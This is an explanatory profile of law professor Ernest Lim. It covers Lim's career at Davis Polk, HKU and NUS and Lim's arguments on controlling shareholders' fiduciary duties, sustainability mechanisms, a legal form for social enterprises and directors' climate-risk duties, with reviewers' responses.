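# Ernest Lim: career and scholarship in corporate law, sustainability and artificial intelligence

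## Who is Ernest Lim, and what posts has Lim held?

Ernest Lim is the Chan Sek Keong Professor of Private Law at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and a vice dean of its law faculty. Private law governs relations between people and companies, and includes contract, tort, property and company law. Lim mainly studies company law, especially the duties of directors and large shareholders in Asia. Lim has also written on how company law can serve sustainability and, since 2021, on artificial intelligence (AI).

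Lim has written three monographs, all for Cambridge University Press: *A Case for Shareholders' Fiduciary Duties in Common Law Asia* (2019), *Sustainability and Corporate Mechanisms in Asia* (2020) and *Social Enterprises in Asia* (2023). In *Spotlight on Ernest Lim (NY/HK, ’08)*, an interview with Davis Polk, a former employer, Lim described the three as a single project on using company law to promote "social and environmental good by reducing conflicts of interest". AI is Lim's newest subject. Seven of the thirty full-length journal articles listed in Lim's March 2026 CV are about AI, and all seven appeared in 2021 or later.

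### Education and legal practice

Lim studied law at NUS from 1998 to 2002, earning an undergraduate degree (LLB). Lim then took a master's degree (LLM) at Harvard Law School in 2003–04 and the Bachelor of Civil Law, a postgraduate degree despite its name, at Oxford in 2007–08.

From 2008 to 2011 Lim was an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, in the New York and Hong Kong offices of the American law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell. Lim worked mainly on capital markets, where companies raise money by selling shares or bonds to investors. According to Davis Polk, Lim began practising corporate law at another firm. Lim's CV does not list that firm and has gaps for 2002–03 and 2004–07.

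Lim told Davis Polk that legal practice was interesting but less "intellectually exciting and fruitful" than academic work, which leaves room for original ideas. Lim also credits the firm's deals with a lasting preference for ideas that apply to concrete problems. Cross-border deals were also good training in running large teams, a skill Lim later needed as co-editor of two handbooks, one on private law and AI with 37 authors and one on climate change and private law with 61. Lim advises lawyers who want to make the same move to write a little every day, since few law schools now hire anyone without publications. Lim's first listed publication, a short piece in the *Tort Law Review*, appeared in 2011, the year of the move. One of Lim's first full-length articles, on the liability of firms that sponsor share offerings in Hong Kong (2013), stays close to capital markets practice.

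### Hong Kong, Singapore and a late doctorate

The University of Hong Kong hired Lim as an assistant professor in 2011 and granted Lim tenure, a permanent post, in 2014. Lim moved to NUS in 2017 as a tenured associate professor and became a full professor in July 2021. According to NUS Law's announcement, *Ernest Lim has been promoted to full Professor* (2021), the Singapore Court of Appeal had cited Lim's work on attribution (the rules for deciding whose acts and knowledge count as the company's), and lawyers had cited it before the UK Supreme Court.

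Lim began a DPhil in law at Oxford in 2017, three years after first getting tenure, and finished it in 2019 while on the staff at NUS. Academics more often complete a doctorate before getting tenure. Lim had already published ten full-length articles by the end of 2015.

A comparison of the two texts suggests that the 2019 book is an enlarged version of Lim's thesis, *Controlling shareholders and fiduciary duties in common law Asia* (2019). In the thesis, Lim argues that controlling shareholders should owe fiduciary duties to their companies. A controlling shareholder, often a family or a state, has enough votes to decide who runs the company. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally for another's benefit rather than one's own. Lim uses "common law Asia" to mean a group of Asian jurisdictions with English-derived law, and the thesis covers the listed companies of four of them: Singapore,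 Hong Kong, Malaysia and India.

According to its summary, *A Case for Shareholders' Fiduciary Duties in Common Law Asia* (Lim, 2019) covers the same four jurisdictions as the thesis, makes the same claim about controlling shareholders and addresses the same questions: why the law should impose the duties, when, by whom and how. But the book is broader, because Lim extends the duties to institutional investors, such as pension funds, which have no chapter of their own in the thesis. Lim also argues in part of the thesis's second chapter that the general meeting of shareholders acts as the company's agent, and makes this one of the book's three main claims. The thesis runs to about 99,000 words and the book to 628 pages. Oxford's archive received the thesis in March 2019 and the book came out that July, so Lim must have prepared the two more or less together. A journal article with nearly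 the same title as the thesis had appeared in 2018.

### Present roles

Lim holds an endowed chair, a permanent named post funded by a donor. According to *Growing Knowledge Via Generosity*, an article about the donation, Lin Tah Hwa gave NUS $2 million to create the post, which is named after Lin's friend Chan Sek Keong, Singapore's third chief justice. The money is meant to help the faculty attract and keep scholars of private law. NUS Law's *Named Professorships* (2022), a list that the faculty has since updated, dates the gift to 2023. Lim became the first holder about two years later, on 1 November 2025, according to *Letter from the Dean* by the law dean, Simester (2026), who attributes the appointment to Lim's standing in corporate law and in private law more generally.

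Lim has been vice dean for faculty development since 2023, a job that involves looking after academics' careers. Lim told Davis Polk that part of it is to "support and champion the work of colleagues", especially those who do not yet have tenure. Lim also chaired the committee that searches for new academics from 2021 to 2025, has chaired a committee on mid-term reviews since 2023, and became chair of the committee on promotion and tenure in 2026.

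Two other posts concern AI. One is at the law faculty's Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & the Law (TRAIL), which David Tan was already directing when Lim and Tan Cheng Han joined him in July 2025. An earlier CV, Lim (2023), already lists membership of the centre. TRAIL employs research fellows and organises conferences. One in August 2025, on intellectual property and technology, involved the law schools of Columbia, Oxford and Tsinghua and drew more than 100 people.

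Since 2025 Lim has also co-chaired an AI taskforce at NUS. The CV lists the taskforce but does not describe its remit. Simester reports that the law faculty is bringing commercial legal AI tools into the degree, that students practise cross-examination on an AI witness, and that the faculty will build a language model for Singapore law with Google. Simester does not say whether the taskforce was involved in these projects.

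In April 2026 Simester announced that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research institute on technology, had made Lim a faculty associate, an appointment missing from Lim's March 2026 CV. This is an affiliation, not a job at Harvard. Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Welcomes 2025-26 New Community Members* (2025) shows the title going to professors at other universities, such as Jonathan Choi of Washington University's law school, and lists it separately from "fellow" and "affiliate". Lim is not on that September 2025 list of newcomers, so the appointment probably came between then and April 2026. Simester also says Lim is the first academic from Asia to receive the title, but this is NUS's own claim and does not appear on the Berkman Klein Center's page about Lim.

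### Outside service, visiting posts and prizes

Lim has been an unpaid non-executive director of the Commonwealth Climate and Law Initiative since 2023. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Commonwealth Climate and Law Initiative*, the group publishes legal opinions and handbooks on how far existing law requires directors and trustees to deal with climate change and when they may be liable for failing to do so. Lim wrote two papers for the group in 2021, on Hong Kong and Singapore. Lim also sits on the editorial board of the *Asian Journal of Comparative Law*, and in 2024–25 served on the panel that selects cases for the *Singapore Law Reports*, the official record of important judgments.

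Most of Lim's visiting posts have been in Europe. Lim visited Tel Aviv University in 2014, then held fellowships at two Oxford colleges, St Catherine's (2015) and Magdalen (2022), visited the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Germany in 2018, and was a visiting professor at Groningen in the Netherlands in 2024. Lim has returned most often to the Centre for Transnational Legal Studies in London, where students from several countries' law schools study together. Georgetown Law lists courses that Lim taught there in spring 2019 and in autumn 2025, the second time as academic co-director. According to Georgetown Law's *NUS CTLS Summer Scholars in Residence 2024* (2024), Lim was also there in summer 2024 to work on corporate human rights due diligence, the checks that a company makes for abuses in its own business and among its suppliers.

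The Society of Legal Scholars, an association of law academics in Britain and Ireland, awarded Lim's first book joint second place in the Peter Birks Book Prize for 2020. The Inner Temple, one of the four societies to which English barristers belong, longlisted *Social Enterprises in Asia* for its main book prize in 2025. That year the European Corporate Governance Institute made Lim a research member.

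### The company, its directors and its shareholders

Lim's arguments start from a few rules that Singapore, Hong Kong, Malaysia and India inherited from English law. A company is legally a person separate from its owners. It holds property, makes contracts and owes debts in its own name, and its shareholders ordinarily risk only the money they put in. The classic case is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), on which Lim has written two pieces. Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held nearly all the shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords refused to make him pay its debts.

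A company cannot act by itself, so directors run it and owe it directors' duties of loyalty, proper purpose and care. Loyalty is the fiduciary duty, under which directors may not, for example, keep for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company. Proper purpose means that directors may use a power only for the purposes for which it was given, so they may not issue new shares just to stay in office.

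Shareholders, by contrast, elect the directors and approve some large decisions, but may ordinarily vote as they please, even selfishly. In the thesis, Lim groups the traditional reasons for this under three heads: a vote is a piece of the shareholder's property, shareholders may bind themselves by contract to vote in a certain way, and they are not the company's agents. *North-West Transportation v Beatty* (1887), one of the cases Lim cites, shows how far the rule goes. A director sold a steamship to the company and then used his own votes as a shareholder to get the sale approved. The Privy Council, then the highest court for Britain's colonies, upheld the sale. This freedom has limits, and courts can intervene when a majority treats the minority with unfair prejudice.

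Whether that freedom matters depends on who holds the shares. Where ownership is dispersed, as in many large British and American companies, the biggest investor may have only a few per cent. No single shareholder can do much harm by voting selfishly, but managers may run the company for their own benefit because no shareholder is strong enough to stop them. In much of Asia, ownership is concentrated, and the company is controlled by a family or, in a state-owned enterprise, by a government. Most companies worldwide have controlling shareholders, according to the front matter of Lim's *Sustainability and Corporate Mechanisms in Asia*.

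In an invented listed company, Kestrel Foods, the founding family has 60% of the votes and thousands of small investors share the other 40%. An ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes cast, so the family alone can appoint and remove every director. A special resolution, which the law requires for steps such as a reduction of capital, generally needs 75%. The family will often reach that too. If only half of the small investors' votes are cast, the family has 60 of every 80 votes cast, which is exactly 75%.

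Now suppose the family also owns a warehouse worth $10 million and sells it to Kestrel for $15 million. The family gains $5 million as seller, but because it owns 60% of Kestrel, it bears $3 million of the overpayment. It ends up $2 million richer, and the small investors end up $2 million poorer. Lawyers call such a transfer tunnelling, and the $2 million is a private benefit of control. The smaller the family's stake, the more it gains, provided it keeps control. With 51% of the shares, it would gain $2.45 million.

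Stock exchanges have rules against this. Lim explains in the thesis that in Singapore, shareholders must approve a listed company's deal with an insider if the deal is worth 5% or more of the group's net tangible assets, and the insider may not vote. If Kestrel has net tangible assets of $400 million, the warehouse deal is worth 3.75% of them and needs no vote unless Kestrel made other deals with the family in the same year. The family can also profit at Kestrel's expense without a deal, by taking a business opportunity that Kestrel would have wanted. A director who did so would breach a duty to the company, but the family owes Kestrel no such duty unless a court treats it as a director.

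## What does Lim argue about the duties of directors and controlling shareholders?

Lim's early articles in this field examine how courts should apply the fiduciary duties that directors already owe. In the 2019 book, Lim turns to controlling shareholders, who ordinarily owe no such duties.

### Three articles on directors

The articles concern the UK Companies Act 2006, which put directors' duties, until then mostly case law, into statute. Section 175 requires directors to avoid conflicts of interest, so a director who takes up a deal that the company might have wanted is usually in breach. But section 175(4)(a) excuses the director if the situation cannot reasonably be regarded as likely to give rise to a conflict. Lim (2013), in *Directors' Fiduciary Duties*, proposes that courts applying this exception should consider whether the company had already turned the opportunity down in good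 faith, fully informed and without bias. They should also ask whether the opportunity arose before or after the director resigned and, if before, whether it fell within the scope of the company's business. Finally, they should ask whether it was a "maturing business opportunity", roughly one that the company was already pursuing.

Gibbs (2015), a company lawyer with a rival account, rejects most of this in *Conflicts of Interest and Corporate Opportunities*. Gibbs thinks courts should ask what the director took responsibility for, and that the company's line of business is a poor guide to that. Companies also keep their plans secret, so Gibbs asks whether, if corporate documents fix the scope of the business, Apple's directors could have gone into smart watches before Apple announced any. Gibbs adds that English courts have never excused a director because the company had refused the opportunity,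 and that they ask whether an opportunity was maturing only to work out why a director resigned. The secrecy objection is a good one against a test based on published documents, but it is weaker if a court can hear evidence of unannounced plans.

Lim (2014), in *Directors' duties*, argues that courts should decide certain cases about misuse of directors' powers under section 171(a) rather than section 171(b). Section 171(a) requires directors to obey the company's constitution, while section 171(b) requires them to use their powers only for proper purposes. The usual authority for the proper purpose duty is *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), in which directors issued new shares to turn a majority into a minority and help a takeover bidder they preferred. Lim argues that the judges in this and similar cases spoke of purposes but in substance found a breach of an implied term of the constitution,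 meaning an unwritten term that the document needs. Lim also argues that senior courts have already used implied terms to control directors' discretion and have worked out when to imply them, whereas the proper purpose test causes recurring problems and has a faulty rationale. The choice of section may affect who can sue, because judges have disagreed on whether an improper share issue wrongs only the company or also infringes the members' own rights.

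Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they believe will promote the company's success. Courts ordinarily step in only if no reasonable director could have made the decision. In *Judicial Intervention in Directors' Decision-Making Process* (2018), Lim notes that no director of a bank bailed out in the 2008 financial crisis was held liable under the Act, although nobody disputed that the directors had been reckless. Lim accepts that judges should not second-guess business decisions but sees no reason why they should not look hard at how a board reached one. Under Lim's "Heightened Review", a court would consider:

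- whether the board had the expertise that the decision called for;
- whether its members, especially the non-executives, gave the matter enough time and resources;
- whether they considered what was relevant and left out what was not;
- whether the board had working systems for monitoring the business and its risks;
- whether it consulted shareholders first or, failing that, gave them enough information afterwards to question the decision.

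Lim replies to six objections, including that judges have the benefit of hindsight, that the threat of liability would make directors too cautious, and that courts lack business expertise. The last objection applies less to a review of process, because a judge doesn't need to know how to run a bank to tell whether its board read the risk report. But a careful board can still make a bad decision, so the review would detect poor procedure more reliably than poor judgement.

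### The freedom to vote selfishly

None of this applies to a controlling shareholder who is not on the board. In *Controlling shareholders and fiduciary duties in common law Asia*, the thesis behind the 2019 book, Lim begins by arguing against the reasons for letting shareholders vote as they please.

Judges have often called a vote property but, according to Lim, have never explained why. Even if a vote is property, its owner may not use it to harm others. Lim also argues that in most of the leading cases the company lost nothing. In *North-West Transportation v Beatty* (1887), the court found that the price was fair, that the company needed a steamer and that no other was available. *Pender v Lushington* (1877) was about members' right to have their votes counted, after the chairman of a meeting had refused to count some. As for the argument from contract, *Puddephatt v Leith* (1916) shows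 only that a court will hold a shareholder to a promise about how to vote.

Two decisions are harder to explain this way. In *Northern Counties Securities v Jackson & Steeple* (1974), a company had promised a court that it would issue some shares, and the judge held that its shareholders could vote against the issue even if that put the company in contempt. In *Wilkinson v West Coast Capital* (2007), the court allowed directors who were also controlling shareholders to withhold the shareholder consent that the company needed for an acquisition, then make the acquisition themselves. Lim thinks both decisions are wrong, which makes Lim's reading more convincing as a case for reform than as an account of the present law. Lim returned to the subject with John Lowry in *Reconsidering the Rule on Shareholders' Exercise of Voting Powers* (2020), an article in the *Journal of Business Law*.

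Lim rejects the remaining reason, which is that shareholders are not the company's agents. An agent acts for another person and can change that person's legal position. Lim argues that the general meeting fits this definition. Statute and the company's constitution empower it to make certain decisions that bind the company, such as approving a large sale of assets. Because the assets belong to the company and not to the shareholders, the meeting must be deciding on the company's behalf. The rival view, which English judges took from German law and some Asian courts have endorsed, is that the meeting is an organ of the company and acts *as* the company. Lim replies that shareholders could then unanimously agree to take the company's assets for themselves, which the law forbids.

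If the general meeting is an agent, it owes the company fiduciary duties, and a court could block or cancel a resolution that breached them. But this does not make any single shareholder liable, because even a 60% shareholder acts for the company only through a meeting. Lim accepts this and argues for the duties of controlling shareholders on separate grounds.

### Why existing protections are not enough

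One study that Lim cites found that families controlled 75.6% of listed companies in Hong Kong. Many controllers in the four jurisdictions hold their shares through pyramids. For example, if a family owns all of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C, the family controls C but has only about 26% of the economic interest in it. If the family takes $5 million out of C, it bears $1.3 million of the loss.

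Lim accepts that controlling shareholders can benefit a company. They can monitor managers more closely than scattered shareholders can, they often think long term, and some of their deals with the company help it, such as a loan when no bank will lend. In the thesis, Lim cites research documenting expropriation by controllers in Malaysia, India and Hong Kong but finds no clear evidence of it in Singapore, where Lim's argument rests on the ownership structure and the opportunities for expropriation it creates.

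Each of the four legal systems already has protections, but Lim finds them all deficient. Independent directors review deals with insiders, but the controller can remove them and has a large say in who replaces them. The other shareholders vote only on deals that stock exchange rules cover. A controller who alters the company's constitution must act in good faith for the benefit of the company as a whole, but a plausible reason is enough to satisfy a court. Minority shareholders can also claim unfair prejudice or argue that the controller has acted as a director without formally being one. Lim classes both as remedies after the event and thinks they are inadequate too.

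Lim also objects that some conflicts escape regulation altogether. A controller can take the company's business opportunities, set dividends to suit its own need for cash, or invest in a competitor. It may not need to vote, because directors who know it can dismiss them are likely to listen to its wishes. Lim adds that the reasons for imposing fiduciary duties on directors also apply to controllers: they can exploit their position, they know more than other investors, and no contract can foresee every abuse.

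### What a controller would owe

Lim proposes that controlling shareholders owe the company the two main duties that directors owe it. They would have to act in good faith in the company's best interests and avoid unauthorised conflicts of interest and profits. Authorisation would come from directors who are neither connected to the controller nor nominated by it. The duties would apply when the controller votes on a matter that binds the company and when it uses informal influence. They would not apply to rights that shareholders exercise for themselves, such as inspecting documents. Because the controller would owe the duties to the company, a minority shareholder would normally have to sue on the company's behalf.

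Lim defines the company's interests as its long-term value and viability, which may differ from what its shareholders want. Indian statute and the courts of Singapore and Malaysia already recognise the company's interests as distinct, but Hong Kong law largely equates them with those of shareholders. Lim also classified the stated purposes of the 30 largest listed companies in each jurisdiction. Only 25 of the 120 statements put shareholders first, while 48 covered a wider group, such as employees and customers, and 47 fitted neither description. These statements show how companies describe themselves, which may not be how they behave.

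The earlier example of Kestrel Foods, with its 60% family shareholder, can illustrate the difference the duties would make. Kestrel owns a bottling plant worth $18 million, and a company wholly owned by the family offers $12 million for it. The plant represents 4.5% of Kestrel's net tangible assets, which is below Singapore's 5% threshold, and there are no other family deals that year, so the family may vote. The board puts the sale to the general meeting, where the family's votes alone are enough to approve it. The family gains the $6 million that Kestrel loses but bears 60% of that loss as a shareholder, so it ends up $2.4 million richer at the small investors' expense.

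Under the ordinary voting rule, the family can rely on *Beatty*, and the small investors must find an exception. They could claim unfair prejudice or cite *Menier v Hooper's Telegraph Works* (1874), in which the court held that a majority may not sell the company's assets and keep the proceeds. They might win if the discount is large enough, but they would have to prove its size, and valuers can disagree about what a bottling plant is worth.

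Under the duties Lim argues for, a court would first consider the conflict of interest. The family, as buyer, wanted a low price while Kestrel wanted a high one, and the family used its votes to commit Kestrel to the sale. The family would be in breach unless unconnected directors had authorised the sale. If courts were as strict with controllers as they are with directors, Kestrel could claim the family's $6 million profit without proving that the price was unfair. Even if the family had paid the full $18 million and resold the plant for $20 million, Kestrel could claim the $2 million profit.

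Even if unconnected directors had authorised the sale, the court could ask whether the family had voted in good faith in Kestrel's long-term interests. If it had not, Kestrel could claim compensation for its loss. This second duty matters because Lim's safeguard shares a weakness that Lim finds in the present law: the family can dismiss the directors whose approval it needs. Lim's scheme partly addresses this. A vote to dismiss a director also binds the company, so the family would breach its duty if it removed someone merely for refusing to approve the sale, though that reason would be harder to prove.

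### Who would impose the duties, and on whom else

Legislatures, courts or stock exchanges could introduce the duties. On the Oxford law faculty's blog, Lim suggests that a legislature might let companies opt out on certain conditions. A stock exchange might create two tiers, with the duties applying only to controllers of companies on the first. Companies already listed could choose their tier. This would give companies some say and let investors see which controllers have accepted the duties, but a controller who means to take value from the company has good reason to prefer the second tier. *Contracting Out of Fiduciary Duties* (Lim, 2015) had already considered opt-outs for directors. It examines the theory that fiduciary duties are simply terms of a voluntary undertaking, which would imply that the parties can agree to drop all of them.

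Enforcement would vary by jurisdiction. In the thesis, Lim notes that Indian statute allows class actions, in which many shareholders sue together, and that Hong Kong's regulator can act when a company or its shareholders are harmed. Lim also warns that courts in Malaysia and India are reputed to be less independent than those in Singapore and Hong Kong, and that independence matters most when the government is the controller.

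Lim would also extend the duties to institutional investors. Under stewardship codes, these investors are already meant to protect the long-term success of the companies whose shares they hold. Lim argues that the codes will not achieve this without a legal duty behind them, and that the investors' interests can also conflict with the company's. This proposal goes further than the one about controllers, because a pension fund with 3% of Kestrel could not outvote the family or appoint a director.

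A family that abuses its control of a company usually wants money, but a government may want jobs, cheap electricity or posts for its allies. A government may also regulate the company it controls. Lim acknowledges in the thesis that state ownership has advantages too, since a government can pursue social aims and ignore short-term pressure from the stock market. If the test is the company's long-term value, a government could pursue such aims through a state-owned enterprise as long as it did not sacrifice that value. Lim devoted an article to the subject, *Concentrated Ownership, State-Owned Enterprises and Corporate Governance* (2021), in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, and later applied the idea of the government as a fiduciary to climate change.

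### What reviewers made of the book

Most published comment on the prize-winning book is favourable. In the *Modern Law Review*, Reyes (2020) called the argument "multitextured and tightly knit" and recommended the book without reservation. Reyes considered it the first work to critically examine the idea of the company's interest in common law Asia, and thought its ideas would be useful in other common law countries. Langford (2020), in *Book Review*, described the book as a three-part argument that reconceives the role of shareholders in listed companies.

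Donald (2024), in *A Case for a Shareholders' Fiduciary Duties in Common Law Asia*, described Lim's proposal as "something of a 'silver bullet'" for many corporate governance problems and saw no reason to doubt that it would be effective, "if properly enforced". That is a large condition, given what Lim writes about the courts and regulators of the four jurisdictions. Lim devotes a chapter of the thesis and a part of the book to enforcement. Donald also pointed out that courts in Germany and Delaware, the American state whose law governs many large US companies, already impose fiduciary duties on shareholders who use their power over a company. The proposal is therefore less radical than it looks from London or Singapore, and it can be tested against experience in Germany and Delaware.

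## How does Lim think company law can serve sustainability?

After a 2019 book mainly about what controllers owe their companies, Lim examined companies' responsibilities to the rest of society in *Sustainability and Corporate Mechanisms in Asia* (2020). Lim defines sustainability as companies' responsibility for their impact on society and the steps they should take to address it, including building environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters and human rights into strategy and daily operations. The definition covers both legal requirements and voluntary action. Lim avoids the older term "corporate social responsibility" partly because writers disagree about whether obeying the law is part of it.

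Lim thinks companies should pursue sustainability because it is good for business and because it is right. To support the business reason, Lim cites a study in which companies that focused on the sustainability risks material to them outperformed others by 3% to 8%. Much of the evidence Lim cites is correlational, and profitable companies may have more to spend on sustainability. Edmund Lee, reviewing the book in the *Modern Law Review*, found both reasons persuasive.

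The book covers Singapore, Hong Kong, Malaysia and India again, and compares six legal mechanisms: sustainability reporting, gender diversity on boards, directors who represent groups such as employees, stewardship codes, directors' duty to act in the company's best interests, and liability for harm. Families control more listed companies there than governments do, but Lim concentrates on state-owned enterprises because they have more power and a greater effect on society. Lim thinks governments have helped sustainability by pursuing social aims through these companies, but that their conflicts of interest can work against it.

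### Reporting when one shareholder is in control

Sustainability reporting in Singapore and Hong Kong relied on "comply or explain", a British technique that requires a company to follow a standard or publicly say why it has not. In 2016 the Singapore Exchange adopted such a rule for yearly reports in which listed companies identify and evaluate their material ESG factors.

The technique leaves investors to judge the explanation. In Britain, institutional investors together hold most of the shares, so they can vote against the directors if they are dissatisfied. Koh (2022), reviewing the book in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, found Lim's account of why the technique works poorly in other jurisdictions "illuminating". The technique depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold where ownership is concentrated and the government is both regulator and shareholder. Lim also discusses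 the lack of guidelines and independent assessment, and the difficulty of holding state-owned enterprises to account.

Suppose Kestrel Foods, the invented company whose founding family has 60% of the votes, draws most of its water from a river that is drying up. Kestrel leaves water out of its report and explains in one line that it is still collecting data. The small investors may think this explanation is weak, but only the family has enough votes to remove the directors, and it may prefer that Kestrel not report on its water use.

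Lim proposes an oversight mechanism and sanctions. Lim considers giving the oversight role to auditing firms or other private bodies, which would avoid leaving a government to police companies it controls. An outside assessor could check whether Kestrel lacked the data, and a penalty would discourage it from giving a poor explanation. But if Kestrel chose its own assessor, the family would have a large say in the choice, so the reliability of the check depends heavily on who appoints and pays the assessor.

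### Investors, boards and liability

Britain issued the first stewardship code for institutional investors in 2010, and Lim argues that Singapore, Hong Kong and Malaysia copied it with little thought for their different ownership structures. In *Can a Global Legal Misfit be Fixed?*, Lim and Puchniak (2021) point out that outside Britain and the United States, institutional investors are collectively minority shareholders in most listed companies. Even if a code made them all active, they could not outvote the controlling shareholder. Lim and Puchniak know of only one code aimed at a type of controlling shareholder, a Singapore code for family businesses.

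Lim and Puchniak consider rewriting the codes, changing the stock exchange rules on deals with insiders and relying on directors' duties. They conclude that codes might nudge controllers but that "hard law will likely be necessary". They warn that governments and controllers may use the codes as a "smoke screen". Koh thought that a planned revision of Singapore's code might meet some of Lim's concerns, though a revision aimed only at investors would not affect the controller. In 2026, Lim and L. L. Lan published an article on how ESG funds engage with companies in Asia.

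The controller's power over appointments complicates efforts to change who sits on the board. Lim compares a quota for women directors, as in India, with softer methods such as targets and "name and shame". A controller can fill a quota with relatives or allies, and Lim discusses both nepotism and the government connections of women directors in state-owned enterprises. Lim also examines the German system, in which employees elect some of a large company's directors. Because the controller does not choose these directors, they may be better able to resist it.

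Lim sees more promise in directors' duty to act in the company's best interests. Indian statute also requires directors to consider employees, the community and the environment, but Lim thinks this duty is hard to interpret and enforce. Lim suggests that statute could let public authorities and the affected groups enforce the duty. Koh objects that Lim does not say how. Koh adds that more potential claimants could make boards defensive and discourage innovation unless the duty has clear limits.

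Lim prefers the approach of Singapore and Malaysia, where the company has interests distinct from those of its shareholders. Xi Chao, reviewing the book in the *Journal of Comparative Law*, valued its evidence that common law systems differ more on sustainability than some theorists assume. Koh doubts that Singapore has moved as far from putting shareholders first as Lim suggests, because shareholders decide which powers the board has and can forgive directors' breaches of duty. This matters most in a controlled company. If Kestrel's directors neglected its water supply, its controlling family might vote to forgive them, unless the family owed the fiduciary duties that Lim proposed in 2019.

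Lim's proposal on liability is more radical. Shareholders ordinarily risk only the money they put in, so if a subsidiary pollutes a river and then runs out of money, the victims may get nothing from its parent company. Courts have made exceptions, as in *Chandler v Cape* (2012), where the English Court of Appeal held a parent company liable to a man who had developed an asbestos disease while working for its subsidiary. Lim would go further and make the controlling shareholder liable, and also proposes liability within networks of companies. Making the controlling shareholder liable would place responsibility on the shareholder best able to prevent the harm, but it would also weaken the protection that encourages people to invest in risky businesses.

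### A legal form for social enterprises

Most companies pursue sustainability alongside profit, but a social enterprise, as Lim defines it, is a business that puts social good first. Examples include lenders who make very small loans to poor people and firms that train and employ disabled workers. Lim proposed a new legal form for such businesses in *A New Legal Form for Social Enterprises in Asia*, a 2022 article in the *American Journal of Comparative Law*, and developed it in the 2023 book. *Social Enterprises in Asia* (Lim, 2021), a blog post about the article, lists the same five elements as the book, except that the book adds the measurement of social impact.

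In *Social Enterprises in Asia* (2023), Lim writes that only three of 48 Asian jurisdictions, Thailand, Vietnam and South Korea, have a separate legal form for social enterprises. Elsewhere, most social enterprises are private companies limited by shares, including 69% of those in a Singapore survey and 58% in an Indian one.

Lim argues that existing legal forms do not resolve three conflicts of interest. In a bakery that trains and employs former prisoners, for example, the founder may want to spend the profits on more trainees while an investor wants a dividend. Investors may also disagree about how much profit to give up. Customers who pay extra for the bread, and governments that give grants, cannot easily tell whether the bakery is keeping its promises.

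Ordinary company law doesn't require the bakery to put its trainees first. In Hong Kong, directors must generally serve the members' financial interests, and in all four jurisdictions only shareholders have governance rights. The founder could write the social purpose into the constitution, but new majority investors might later vote to remove it. Lim finds that societies and companies limited by guarantee, which charities often use, do not solve the problem either. These forms generally have no shares to sell, and Matsumoto (2025), in a review of *Social Enterprises in Asia*, observes that being able to raise money from investors is one of the main advantages of a social enterprise over a non-profit organisation.

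Under Lim's proposed form:

- the enterprise must on the whole put social benefit above profit, except where this would seriously harm its financial viability;
- the directors' duty to act in its best interests means a duty to protect and promote that purpose;
- the enterprise must choose one of five ways to protect its beneficiaries' interests, such as an advisory panel, a right to appoint directors or a regulator that acts for them;
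- it must publish an annual report and work out which measures of its impact, if any, suit the people who need the information;
- it must reinvest at least 55% of its profits in its social purpose, with tax relief for the enterprise or its investors.

The last rule is looser than the British one. A community interest company, the UK's legal form for social enterprises, may distribute no more than 35% of its profits as dividends. If the bakery made $100,000 in profit, its investors could receive up to $45,000 under Lim's rule but only $35,000 under the British cap. Lim also thinks tax relief should compensate investors for whatever they lose through the restriction.

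Matsumoto questions this, because some investors accept low returns for the sake of the social result, but also asks whether the proposals as a whole might deter investors. Generous tax relief is wasteful if most investors would accept low returns anyway, and may be essential if they would not. Yan (2025), in *Review of Social Enterprises in Asia*, thinks only experience will show whether the incentives attract more private money.

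It can also be hard to tell whether an enterprise puts social benefit first. Lim would compare its spending on social benefit with its spending on making a profit. This works for a company that sells clothes and funds a school, but less well for the bakery, where the same wages support former prisoners and pay for making the bread it sells. Yan adds that "social benefit" itself needs a definition, for example to decide whether it covers a bulk-buying scheme that members of a community set up only for themselves.

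Lim would let beneficiaries or their representatives sue directors on the enterprise's behalf, and give regulators a role in enforcement. Yan replies that shareholders could still dissolve the company or amend its constitution, and that Lim does not settle who counts as a beneficiary. For example, it is unclear whether the bakery must give rights to every former prisoner it might hire. Yan suggests relying more on regulators if private enforcement proves unworkable.

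Lim cites a 2020 index of 128 countries and territories that ranked Singapore 3rd for regulatory enforcement and 6th for civil justice, while India came 74th and 98th. Lim therefore wants all four jurisdictions to adopt the five elements but vary the details according to how well their courts and regulators work.

Reviewers also asked whether a new form is necessary. Yan notes that British Council surveys do not suggest that existing forms are a major barrier. Lo (2024), in *Social Enterprises in Asia*, argues that the common law may be more flexible than Lim suggests. In Hong Kong, for instance, directors must obey the company's constitution, and a member can ask a court to stop the company from acting against its stated objects. But Lo agrees with Lim that the law is uncertain, that members can delete the objects and that a ready-made form would save costs. Present law allows social enterprises,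 so the case for reform is mainly that it protects their purpose too little.

Andreadakis (2024) was almost wholly favourable about *Social Enterprises in Asia*. Andreadakis thought the book's regional focus might limit its usefulness to some readers, but that its principles would apply elsewhere.

### Climate risk as a matter for directors

Lim thinks directors must deal with climate change even without a new legal form or statute. In April 2021 Lim co-wrote a legal opinion on directors' responsibilities under Singapore law with a team led by the senior barrister Jeffrey Chan Wah Teck. The Commonwealth Climate and Law Initiative, which commissioned the opinion, says its core message is that directors must consider climate change now, in both governance and disclosure, or risk liability later.

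*Directors' Liability and Climate Risk* (Lim, 2021), a white paper for the same group, extends the opinion's analysis. Lim divides the risks to companies into physical damage, such as flooding; the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy, such as new taxes or unusable fossil fuel assets; and lawsuits. Lim argues that because these risks can harm a company financially, directors who leave them out of their decisions breach their existing duties to act in good faith in the company's best interests and to use reasonable diligence. Section 157 of Singapore's Companies Act contains a version of both duties and makes breaching them a crime.

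A sincere belief that climate change does not matter would not necessarily protect a director. Courts also ask whether an intelligent and honest person in the director's position could have thought the decision was in the company's interests. In December 2020, Singapore's financial regulator issued guidelines telling the boards of banks, insurers and asset managers to oversee environmental risk. The guidelines were not binding, but Lim expected them to set the standard for responsible institutions.

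Lim also argues that companies may breach the Singapore Exchange's rules if they fail to disclose climate risks. Shareholders could enforce the directors' duties by suing on the company's behalf or, in some cases, by claiming oppression, Singapore's counterpart to an unfair prejudice claim.

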